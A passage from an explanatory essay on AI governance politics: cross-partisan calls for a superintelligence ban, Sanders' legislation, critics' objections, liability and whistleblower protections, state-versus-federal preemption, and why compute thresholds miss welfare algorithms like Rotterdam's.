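Several alliances now include members of both sides. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, signed it. The institute also backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the campaign group Pause AI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Two other supporters of the declaration, the American Federation of Teachers and the campaign group Ekō, had joined the People's AI Action Plan. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global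 moratorium*.

Sanders has moved furthest. In February 2026 he warned mainly about jobs and billionaires, but when he announced the data-centre bill in March, he included "our very survival as human beings" in a list of concerns. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Eight days later he introduced the ban, which employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed.

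Sanders kept making his earlier argument. In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. Sanders responded by asking the "new Democratic majority" in Congress to stop the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs", freeze data centres, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a pause and a ban. A pause or a ban would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

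Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down. Fithian wants companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates with China, and he says this would take power "out of industry leaders' hands". Many safety researchers want such a halt, and Fithian argues for it using the critics' concern about who holds power.

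Other critics have not joined. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to the same warnings that superintelligence is not coming and that the risk is "the technofascists". According to Fakti.bg, Gebru told CNN that treating AI mainly as a national security issue can take decisions about it out of public debate. Even if the danger is real, her objection applies to some safety measures, such as a secret inspection agency, which citizens would find hard to question.

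### Laws both could support

Liability law would make companies pay for harm, so critics and safety researchers both have reason to support it. It could cover both a false fraud accusation and a break-in by AI agents. But it is weak for very large and very small harms. In the invented example above, the disaster costs 200 times what the company is worth, while someone who has lost €300 may not be able to afford a lawyer. Compulsory insurance could help with large accidents, and collective lawsuits with small losses, but no court can compensate people after extinction.

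Protection for whistleblowers also has wide appeal. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. A law's wording determines which of these dangers it covers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it would not help a city programmer who found that a welfare model was unfair.

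In the United States, each side has won binding rules mainly through state laws. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, and it passed an audit law that year. Federal override could remove both protections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a bill. Later that month more than 140 groups opposed a new version in Trump's AI Action Plan, which could deny states federal money because of their "AI regulatory climate", according to Demand Progress' *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

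But blocking federal override only keeps the existing rules, and rules for laboratories mostly miss welfare offices and police. Even if Rotterdam had trained its model on 100,000 people, checking 315 inputs at nine levels of 500 trees would have taken very roughly

100,000 × 315 × 9 × 500 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations

California's threshold is about 700 trillion times higher. Any plausible computing limit that covered both Rotterdam's model and GPT-6.2 Astra would also cover almost every spreadsheet.

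A law can address both sides' concerns by regulating uses as well as models. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, puts separate duties on the makers of the most powerful general models, and classifies systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. Enforcing the rules for high-risk systems will depend on inspectors who visit ordinary offices, look at how staff use a score, and have the authority to stop them. In Rotterdam, such an inspector could have asked why nobody had used the city's own bias test.
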